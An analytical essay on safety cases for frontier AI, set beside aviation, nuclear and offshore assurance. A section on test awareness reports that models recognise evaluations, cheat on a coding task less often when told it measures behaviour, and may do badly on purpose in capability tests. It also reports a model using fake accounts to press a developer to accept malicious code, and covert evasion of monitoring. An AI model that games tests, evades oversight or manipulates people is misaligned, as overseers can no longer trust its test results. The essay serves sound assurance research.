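Britain developed the safety case for industries whose plants differed too much for one set of detailed rules. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, Parliament introduced licences for nuclear sites, and operators had to justify the safety of each plant to inspectors. Offshore oil platforms were still under more detailed rules in 1988, when explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case showing that it had identified and controlled the major hazards of its own platform. Regulations made this compulsory in 1992.

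Safety cases are appealing for AI because they let a regulator demand a justification before anyone knows what detailed rules to write. Two papers from 2024 worked out how this might be done. One of them, *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, distinguished four kinds of argument. An inability argument holds that the model is not capable of causing a catastrophe. A control argument holds that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one. A trustworthiness argument holds that the model could cause a catastrophe but will not, because of the way it behaves. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers whose trustworthiness developers have already established. Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to give way to the others as models improved.

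Marie Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, described a safety case as a document containing a safety objective, an argument, evidence, and a scope that specifies which model and which uses the argument covers. They thought companies could use safety cases to make release decisions and governments could use them in regulation, but they listed a good deal of work that had to be done first.

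### An inability argument, claim by claim

Inability was a natural place to start, because testers can measure what a model is able to do more easily than they can predict what it will choose to do. Later in 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyber attacks. It uses a notation from safety engineering in which every claim needs either evidence or smaller claims to support it. For a model that might help somebody attack a power company, the argument could run as follows:

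1. Releasing the model does not make a serious attack on a power company appreciably more likely.
2. The developer has identified every plausible way in which the model could help, such as finding a flaw in a control system for an attacker who could not find one alone.
3. Each of these depends on some step that a test task represents, and the test task is no harder than the real step.
4. The testers drew out the model's best performance, with the tools, time and number of attempts that an attacker might have, and with its safeguards switched off.
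5. The model failed the tasks.
6. Nothing that happens after the tests, such as further training or better tools, will enable it to succeed.

Claims 2 to 6 together support claim 1, and the argument fails if there is a gap in any of them. Claim 3 is the reason the tasks should be easy. A model that cannot break into a small practice network with no defenders is unlikely to break into a real one. If it does break into the practice network, that proves little about real networks, but the developer can no longer use this argument and needs another.

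Claims 4 and 5 need more testing than they seem to, because even rare success can be enough for an attacker. A landing aid that worked once in a hundred attempts, by contrast, would be useless. A model with a true success rate of 1% on a task has about a 60% chance of failing all 50 attempts in a test. An attacker who could make 500 independent attempts with that model, and could tell when one had worked, would have a 99% chance of at least one success.

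Tests have also become less informative as models have improved. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, has argued that they cannot yet automate AI research, an ability that could abruptly speed up AI development. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument for Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for autonomous work, so they no longer showed the limits of its abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

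In June, METR (2026) gave a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, so it had to rely on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

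By November the argument had weakened further. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help competitors.

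Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. Anthropic can therefore no longer rely on an inability argument for that risk and needs safeguards against it. It still relies on one for new biological weapons, because it judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop them.

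### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

The fullest public test so far of a safety argument for a frontier model is about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic began with a practice run. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of a model's own actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible.

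Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models it had on 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one that it had not released. The hazard is a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by falsifying the results of safety research. Anthropic divides the possible causes into three groups and gives a separate argument for each:

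| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|
| Already known | Causes little expected harm, and safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe |
| Unknown, severe and present everywhere | Very unlikely to exist, and safeguards would be somewhat likely to stop a catastrophe |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Causes little expected harm, and safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe |

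Two further claims cover risks outside the table. The first is that the list of ways harm could occur is good enough, and the second is that probably no one has deliberately misaligned a model.

Everything in the table depends on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic means the ability to deliberately evade the methods it uses to monitor and assess them. If models lack this ability, finding no serious misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Otherwise, a model with a clean record could be either harmless or good at hiding its misalignment. The argument that the models are trustworthy therefore depends on an argument that they are unable to evade oversight.

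In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that their best guess was that the risk was low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or to alignment training, which is meant to give a model the intended aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

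Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. A certification authority would not normally let the applicant veto its findings. Even so, a review is useful when the reviewer accepts the conclusion but rejects much of the reasoning, because it shows which part of the argument will fail first. If the risk is low mainly because the models are not yet capable enough, each more capable model needs a new case, and the old case supports it less than an airliner's safety record supports the case for its successor.

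In its September system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. These ratings are judgements, and nobody has measured a corresponding rate that an engineer could compare with one failure in a billion hours.

### Models that recognise tests

In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test. The cars ran cleanly during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Frontier models raise a similar problem, usually called evaluation awareness or test awareness, when they recognise that somebody is probably testing them. Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, who wrote the detection into the software and could remove it, AI developers did not write this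 recognition into their models.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

Tests of agents differ from real work in ways that a capable model can notice, such as an oddly convenient password left in a file. The formulas for failure-free testing assume that testers draw their cases at random from real operation, and this assumption is false if a model can tell the tests from real work.

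The damage to the evidence is easy to calculate. Let h be an assessor's prior belief that the model would misbehave seriously in real use, and let a be the chance that such a model would nevertheless pass the test. If a well-behaved model always passes, then after a pass the assessor's belief should be

h·a / (h·a + 1 − h)

Suppose h, the assessor's probability that the model misbehaves, is 10%. If a misbehaving model would pass a test only 5% of the time, a pass reduces h to about 0.6%. If a misbehaving model recognises most tests and would pass 90% of the time, a pass reduces h only to 9.1%. Running a thousand more tests of the same kind does not help much, because the model's recognition of tests can produce all the passes.

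The 96% figure does not show how large a is, since a model may suspect a test and still do what it would have done anyway. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases in which suspicion of a test shaped a particular choice. It found them in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

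*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment using a programming task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line to the instructions stating that the task measured behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covered one artificial task over a couple of days, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the result holds more widely, testers who use obvious tests would underestimate cheating by a factor of about five.

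The uncertainty also applies to improved test results. During an AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognized they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A safety case could use the improvement as evidence only if better training caused it.

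Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to study real use, which Anthropic and others also do. This works for faults that are common and not too harmful, but it comes too late for a catastrophe. Testers can also make their tests more realistic, or suppress a model's internal signs that it suspects a test and see whether its behaviour changes. Inability arguments have the same problem, because a model that recognised a capability test could do badly on purpose, and claim 5 in the power-company example would then be false.

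### Warnings from older safety cases

Safety engineers know from their own industries that a safety case can look thorough and still be worthless. In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's recent safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. BAE Systems, which prepared the safety case, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The independent adviser had approved the work without reading it properly. Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork. He wanted safety cases to be much shorter and to be renamed "risk cases"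 to direct attention to what could go wrong.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that people who have to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather engineers try to show that it is unsafe. She also found little evidence that industries with safety cases do better than those without.

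Supporters have partly answered Leveson with Assurance 2.0, the form of safety case that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, which requires writers to look for reasons why each claim might be false and to record how they dealt with them. Anthropic's report lists ways it could be wrong, including the possibility that the model has stronger covert capabilities or more awareness of being tested than Anthropic believes. Unlike the Nimrod's adviser, METR's reviewers plainly read the material they were reviewing. But the developer still wrote the argument, chose most of the evidence and wanted to release the product.

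Other objections are specific to AI. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that regulators concerned about extreme risks pay too much attention to trivial tests and to protections inside the model, when such large threats would require massive assurance. Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York, in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), likewise want the case to cover the whole system in its setting and to keep established norms such as traceability. Lee and colleagues find that AI developers lack a common vocabulary, so a "robustness claim" from one team may mean something quite different from another's.

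Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, thinks AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are still too vague for anybody to confirm or refute. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) proposes that outside investigators work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, testing them in many ways and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. This resembles what Leveson asked for. It would also produce the kind of shared knowledge that aircraft and nuclear engineers already had when they began writing safety cases. Without that knowledge, a regulator has little to judge a case against.

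### Safe use instead of safe models

Bloomfield and Rushby go further. They consider aligning an opaque model intractable and would apply their dependability perspective to general-purpose models too, relying on separate parts, different components that check one another, and a safe fallback state. They think laws should apply to the finished system in its setting, because that is where hazards can be identified.

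The advice works well for a system with a definite purpose, such as a model that plans a day's deliveries for a fleet of vans. Finding a good plan is hard, but an ordinary program can quickly check that no van is overloaded and no driver works too long. Engineers know what harm a bad plan could do and can decide how much assurance the checker needs. Some other outputs allow partial checks. For instance, a bank could submit the same loan application under several names and see whether the answer changes.

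A guard works less well for a general agent that writes software, answers letters and does research. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that correctness is hard even to specify for such work, and that the checking will probably involve more AI. AISI already describes it as typical for one frontier model to review another's actions and written reasoning about its task, and Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the assessment. An assessor then has to examine the checker in the way the guard was supposed to make unnecessary, including asking whether the two models share blind spots. Bloomfield and Rushby want checkers that differ from the main system and are demonstrably more reliable, but demonstrating reliability takes tests, and a model's awareness of being tested may affect those too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*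 that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Hazards from capability pose another difficulty because the harm happens after the output has left the system. The practical safeguard is to control which users can get which outputs. Anthropic sells one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has filters that block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and goes only to vetted customers. This is safe use in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense. As is common with guards, the filters also block some harmless requests, because Anthropic set them to err on the side of caution.

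Bloomfield and Rushby also advised policymakers in October 2025 to concentrate on harm from systems slightly more powerful than existing ones, because they thought human-level AI was a remote prospect. That advice has aged badly, since within about a year METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Their engineering advice doesn't depend on the forecast, though, because giving an agent fewer permissions reduces the harm it can do, whatever its aims.

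### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes instead to restrict general AI to what can be proved safe. This requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or at least that the probability of a violation stays below a stated limit.

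A water tank shows how the parts fit together. In the world model, rain and pipes raise the level by at most 2 metres an hour, and an open drain lowers it by 3. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10 metres. An AI system writes a controller that checks the level every half hour and, if it is above 8 metres, keeps the drain open until the next check. If the level is 8 metres or less at one check, it can be at most 9 by the next. If it is above 8, the open drain removes water faster than it arrives, so the level falls. A tank that starts at 8 metres or below therefore never rises above 9, which meets the specification.

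A proof that an AI-designed controller will keep a tank from overflowing can cover every possible pattern of rain up to a stated maximum, and the assessor doesn't need to know how the AI came up with the design. But if a storm exceeds that maximum and raises the level by five metres an hour, the water can rise from eight metres to 10.5 before the next check. The tank then overflows even though the proof is correct, because the proof assumed less rain.

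Current tools cannot prove much about a large language model directly, so the more promising version of the proposal is to have the model write plans or programs and then prove properties of those. Until recently, the work required for a proof was a serious obstacle even to this approach. In 2009 an Australian team finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years, including developing tools.

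AI models can now write long proofs in languages that a computer checks line by line, which makes proofs less expensive to produce. The checking program is small and conventional, so developers can trust a proof it accepts even if a misaligned model wrote it. Developers could therefore prove much more of the conventional software around a model, including guards, access controls and the programs that confine an agent to its own part of a computer. They could also remove many of the software flaws that a capable model might help an attacker find.

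Making proofs easier to produce helps much less with the world model and the specification. For a model that answers questions about chemistry, the world model would have to predict what each reader does with the answer, and the specification would have to define harm well enough to distinguish a poisoner from a toxicologist. Defining a pedestrian poses the same problem on a much smaller scale. Dalrymple and colleagues know that complete versions are far off. They propose starting with narrower tasks, allowing world models that represent uncertainty, and using AI to help write models and specifications that people can inspect.

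Requiring an AI system to prove that it is safe could work for a tank, a power grid or a chemical plant, because engineers already have equations for much of what matters. The difficult part is then inspecting what has been proved. If an AI system has to prove that the water in a tank never exceeds 10 metres, it might instead prove that the gauge reading never does, which would be true of a gauge stuck at six. The proof checker would accept this, so a reviewer would have to notice the error. A flawless proof that the Boeing 737 MAX's software met its requirements would not have prevented either crash, because the mistake was in the requirements.

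## The arguments for changing the rules and for restricting the systems

Regulators have combined new rules, restrictions and guards differently in each industry, partly because the hazards differ. But people who disagree about the right combination mostly rely on one of two arguments, which apply to aircraft, medical scanners and chatbots alike.

### The argument for restriction

1. Some functions are so critical that they need failure rates too low for testing to show.
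2. Only an understanding of how a component works can close the gap between what testing shows and what such a function needs.
3. Nobody understands neural networks well enough to close that gap.
4. Therefore nobody should trust a neural network with such a function.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept all three premises, although they would still allow a network that has an adequate guard.

The claim about testing follows from arithmetic, and it holds for a function whose failure could destroy an airliner. But the argument doesn't justify restricting the many uses of machine learning that need less reliability. For example, the IDx-DR trial measured the system's errors directly, and a sign reader that only assists an attentive pilot can fail fairly often without doing harm.

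The claim that only understanding can close the gap is too strong. Researchers have used verification tools to prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks for every input in a region, although nobody can say what the individual weights do. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three strategies for making a system dependable. Fault avoidance means building a component with few or no faults. Fault tolerance means catching errors before they cause a failure. Resilience means limiting the harm from a failure and recovering, as when a failed train stops and its operator takes it out of service. Only fault avoidance requires engineers to understand the component. For fault tolerance, they need to understand the guard that catches its errors, and resilience is enough only if people can recover from the failure. A more defensible premise is that somebody must understand whatever the safety argument relies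 on. This premise would permit a drone with a conventional geofence, but not a car whose guard relies on another opaque network to detect pedestrians.

Whether anybody understands neural networks is a matter of degree. Engineers know some properties of a monotone network for certain, and Anthropic can read some of the internal states of its large models. Nobody fully understands conventional systems either, and Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many disasters, including the crash of Air France flight 447, to unexpected interactions between components. For a critical function, however, an assessor needs to know enough to rule out dangerous behaviour that nobody asked for. Explaining most of a network isn't enough, because the danger could lie in the rest. The premise is therefore true of large networks today, but research could make it false.

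### The argument for changing the rules

1. Determinism, traceable requirements and exhaustive verification are means to safety.
2. Other evidence can serve the same end equally well.
3. It is arbitrary to reject equally good evidence because it is of a different kind.
4. Therefore regulators should accept learned components on the strength of other evidence.

Few safety engineers would deny that the principles are a means to safety. Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that DO-178C lets developers use alternative methods if the certifiers agree. DO-178C's supplements have already adapted the rules to other techniques.

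Whether other evidence serves equally well is harder to establish. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a useful test. Evidence has to do more than fit a claim, because it might fit the opposite claim just as well. One measure of its strength is

[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)]

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e | ¬c) is its probability if the claim is false. A result near 1 means strong evidence, and a result near 0 means that the evidence is useless. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements to numbers here, but invented numbers make the idea clearer. Suppose the claim is that an airport sign reader recognises red signs by the signs themselves and not by the grass behind them:

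| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passes a test in which every red sign has grass behind it | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| It passes a test in which no red sign has grass behind it | 95% | 10% | 0.81 |

The test without grass is strong evidence, and reviewers can obtain it without reading any weights, but someone first had to suspect that the grass mattered. Tracing conventional code can reveal a routine that nobody suspected, and learning assurance has no equivalent. Other evidence can therefore replace traceability for dangers that people have thought of, but nobody has shown that it can replace it for dangers they haven't.

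It would indeed be arbitrary to reject evidence that was equally good. The disagreement is about how anyone could know that it was.

### When nobody can measure safety directly

At level D, a regulator could approve some components on traditional evidence and others on statistical evidence, then compare their failure counts. At level A, neither group should have a catastrophic failure for decades, so the counts would not show whether one kind of evidence is better. Defenders of the established principles can therefore reply that an assessor can judge only the means, and that anyone who says new evidence serves the same end is asking the assessor to accept a comparison that nobody can make.

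This reply is a good reason to demand strong indirect evidence. It supports the established means only if there is reason to believe that they work and would also work on a neural network. Structural coverage is an example of one that may not. A single photograph can achieve full coverage of a network, so an assessor who insisted on coverage would enforce the rule without serving its purpose.

### Stating the ends without the means

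NASA and the FAA have worked on a way to define the ends separately. It began with a workshop that the FAA sponsored in December 2015 and produced three "Overarching Properties", which Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains. They are meant to be sufficient for approving anything that goes on an aircraft:

- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is a correct and complete record of what people need from it, including what regulations and the safety assessment require.
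- **Correctness:** the product does what the description requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

None of these properties refers to source code, test coverage or repeatable outputs. Developers may still use DO-178C to show that a product has them, and Holloway stresses that the properties would be an additional route to approval.

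Holloway explains the idea with an imaginary oracle who is always right. If the oracle said a landing system had all three properties, a regulator could approve it without knowing how it was built. No such oracle exists, and Holloway accepts that regulators will still need insight into the development process. Assessors still need evidence, but separating the ends from the means makes clear what that evidence is for.

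An example from General Electric shows how the properties work in practice. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) describes a backup battery that powers an aircraft's data recorder for several minutes if the normal supply fails. Two small networks estimate the battery's charge and state of health, so maintenance staff don't have to charge and discharge it more often than necessary to check it.

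For the state-of-health network, intent requires a complete description of how accurate the estimates must be and for which batteries and conditions. Correctness requires the network to be that accurate in all those conditions. Paul and colleagues trained the networks on a public lithium-ion battery data set, which may not represent the batteries an aircraft would carry. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, report that the team could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness because of doubts about how representative the data were. The team did establish innocuity.

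Approval normally requires all three properties, so this network would fail. The hazard analysis found only minor consequences, so the network needed level D. It might well have passed by the level D route that Dmitriev and colleagues propose under DO-178C, because none of that route's objectives directly addresses this weakness in the data. Changing the rules can therefore make approval harder.

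Innocuity is also difficult to apply to a network. It was written with separable parts in mind, such as functions in a software library that the product never uses, and a network has few of those. Daw and Holloway use the property to cover inputs outside the range that developers have tested. This is sensible, but it shows that even a requirement that states a goal rather than a method can contain assumptions about how engineers build things.

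The working group first tried to write fixed criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, but case studies in 2018 revealed deficiencies in them, and the group then turned to written arguments. Daw and Holloway explain that a checklist works when everyone already agrees on the objectives. With a new technology, the applicant has to propose and justify objectives, and the assessor has to judge the reasoning, which takes training and may lead two assessors to different conclusions.

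Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, tried the approach on a harder case. They assigned level A to a hypothetical system that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. They consider their arguments a strong foundation but say the arguments need further work to become robust and practical. The FAA sponsored the study, but it is not FAA policy.

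### Whether the established rules produce safety

Nobody has conclusively shown that the Overarching Properties are sufficient. Holloway answers that the same is true of the existing rules, although their practical record is impressive.

Graydon and Holloway examined that record after organising a workshop on the subject in 2014. They found little compelling evidence that standards for safety-critical software work. Aviation software has an excellent safety record, but careful developers might produce safe software under any standard or none. The effect of a standard is also hard to measure because accidents are rare, standards have changed, and some assessors may be more lenient than others. Evidence for individual techniques is weak too. For example, experts disagree about the value of MC/DC, the most demanding kind of structural coverage in DO-178C, and there is little public data to settle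 the question.

It isn't even clear what it would mean for a standard to work. Graydon and Holloway describe several possibilities, which have different implications for AI:

| How the standard might produce safety | What might follow for a learned component |
|---|---|
| Its checks catch dangerous mistakes | A new rule must catch the mistakes that the old checks caught |
| It addresses mistakes that caused trouble in the past | It may miss the new mistakes that training introduces |
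| It teaches developers good habits or keeps out incompetent ones | A different but equally demanding standard might do as well |
| It gives certifiers the power to insist on improvements | Certifiers need the knowledge and authority to refuse approval |

Losing traceability may matter less than its defenders fear if safety comes mainly from competent developers and strict certifiers, but the loss could be serious if safety comes from reviewers finding code that no requirement called for. The safety record doesn't show which explanation is right, because the same companies have had competent staff, strict certifiers and traceability together.

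This uncertainty weakens the claim that only the established means can provide assurance, but it doesn't make them safe to discard. Graydon and Holloway warn that people who don't know why a standard works could make a change that seems harmless but disrupts whatever provides the safety. A regulator who replaces traceability with statistics takes that risk, but can limit it by starting where failures do little harm and collecting data on the results.

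### The cost of delay

Keeping the established rules can also do harm, because people may die while a safer technology waits for approval. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this argument about automated cars in the 2017 RAND study that favoured releasing them once they were just 10% safer than human drivers.

In a simplified calculation, if automated cars did a tenth of US driving and were 10% safer than human drivers, they would save about 400 of the roughly 40,000 lives lost on US roads each year. Waiting ten years for cars that were 90% safer would mean about 4,000 more deaths. After that, the better cars would save about 3,600 lives a year under either policy, if they arrived at the same time. The argument for early release therefore depends on it not delaying the better cars. It might bring them sooner, since developers learn from driving on real roads.

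Early release could also backfire. If a series of crashes made the public so hostile that the better cars arrived five years late, 18,000 more people would die. Waiting would save more lives on average if the chance of such a delay were more than about 22% (4,000/18,000). Nobody knows this probability, and better assurance before release should reduce it.

The argument also depends on the early cars being safer. A developer would need about 20 billion miles of driving to have an even chance of showing statistically that a car's death rate is 10% below the human average. A regulator who approved the car before then might approve one that is more dangerous than a human driver. Much larger improvements can be detected far sooner, as in Waymo's injury figures, so the argument against delay is most convincing for systems that are already much safer than what they replace.

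The case for changing the rules also depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Airliners crash so rarely that replacing their conventional software early could save few lives. Software that does something new can save more. Graydon and Holloway give the example of enhanced ground proximity warning systems, which warn pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. Simple hardware could not do this, so more people would have died under a rule against complex software. EASA also states that some AI applications allow safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. Delaying these applications would delay those improvements, and regulators should take that into account.

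### Whether accommodation lowers thresholds

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that accommodating AI leads people to accept more danger than they otherwise would. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought experts should measure risks and a democratic society should decide, through its institutions, which to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit comparable to the risks of everyday life, about 100 deaths a year per million people.

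According to Khlaaf and West, governments have set no comparable limits for AI, so developers have chosen their own. They add that developers use established terms in new ways. Conventionally, a risk analysis leads to a threshold, and a safety case then shows that the system meets it. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework also uses the safety case to set the threshold. The same people could then decide how much risk is acceptable and whether their product meets the threshold.

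It is easier to notice that a safety requirement has been weakened when the requirement is a number. At safety integrity level (SIL) 1, a safety function may fail up to once in every ten times it is needed, while at SIL 4 the limit is once in 10,000, so moving a system from SIL 4 to SIL 1 clearly lowers the requirement. A promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" contains no figure, so its meaning can shift without anyone announcing a change.

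Khlaaf and West probably make the older process look more democratic than it was. Graydon and Holloway describe ISO 26262 as an industry consensus document and point out that it doesn't guarantee any recognised level of acceptable risk. Car companies therefore had a large part in deciding what was safe enough long before they used neural networks.

The evidence for erosion also comes mainly from defence. Khlaaf and West report that a US military task force on foundation models evaluated general capabilities instead of safety in particular uses, and was followed by a unit for rapid experimentation. This is clearer evidence of weaker evaluation than of a looser limit on risk. Khlaaf and West expect the effects to spread because military and civilian standards influence each other. Civil aviation has so far been more cautious, since its draft standard for machine learning stops at level C.

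They also reject average human performance as a safety threshold, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. That conflicts with the usual argument against delay. For cars, comparison with human drivers is still relevant because it shows whether total deaths would fall. But it can't show whether a single fault could affect a thousand cars on the same evening, so a regulator needs a separate limit for that.

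### How anyone could tell

EASA says the introduction of AI "cannot lower safety expectations", but expectations could stay the same while actual safety fell. For example, a regulator might keep the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours and accept weaker evidence that an aircraft meets it. EASA's paper lists sensible questions for authorities to ask about data, robustness and monitoring, but it gives no measure that would show whether this had happened.

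A regulator can sometimes ask for less evidence without weakening safety standards. EASA might not require assurance of an AI tool if somebody fully and independently checked its output, because the check would provide the safety.

A decline in safety would show up very slowly in accident records. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year with a learned component that fails catastrophically once in 100 million hours, ten times the permitted rate. The fleet would have one such accident about every 33 years. The chance of none in the first ten years would be about 74%, so the regulator could easily conclude that safety had not changed. Reports of lesser failures would give an earlier warning, but only of dangers that cause such failures before they cause a catastrophe.

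An experiment could compare the two kinds of assurance more directly. Graydon and Holloway mention studies that plant defects in code and count how many the inspectors find. Researchers could do the same with networks by training some to rely on misleading clues, such as the grass behind a sign, and mixing them with sound ones. Some teams would use learning assurance to look for the faulty networks, while others would use DO-178C to look for faults of similar severity in conventional programs. If the teams using learning assurance missed many more faults, approving networks at the same criticality level on the basis of learning assurance would probably lower safety. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and experienced assessors are difficult to recruit. But the experiment could give a regulator some evidence within a few years, much sooner than the accident record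 could.
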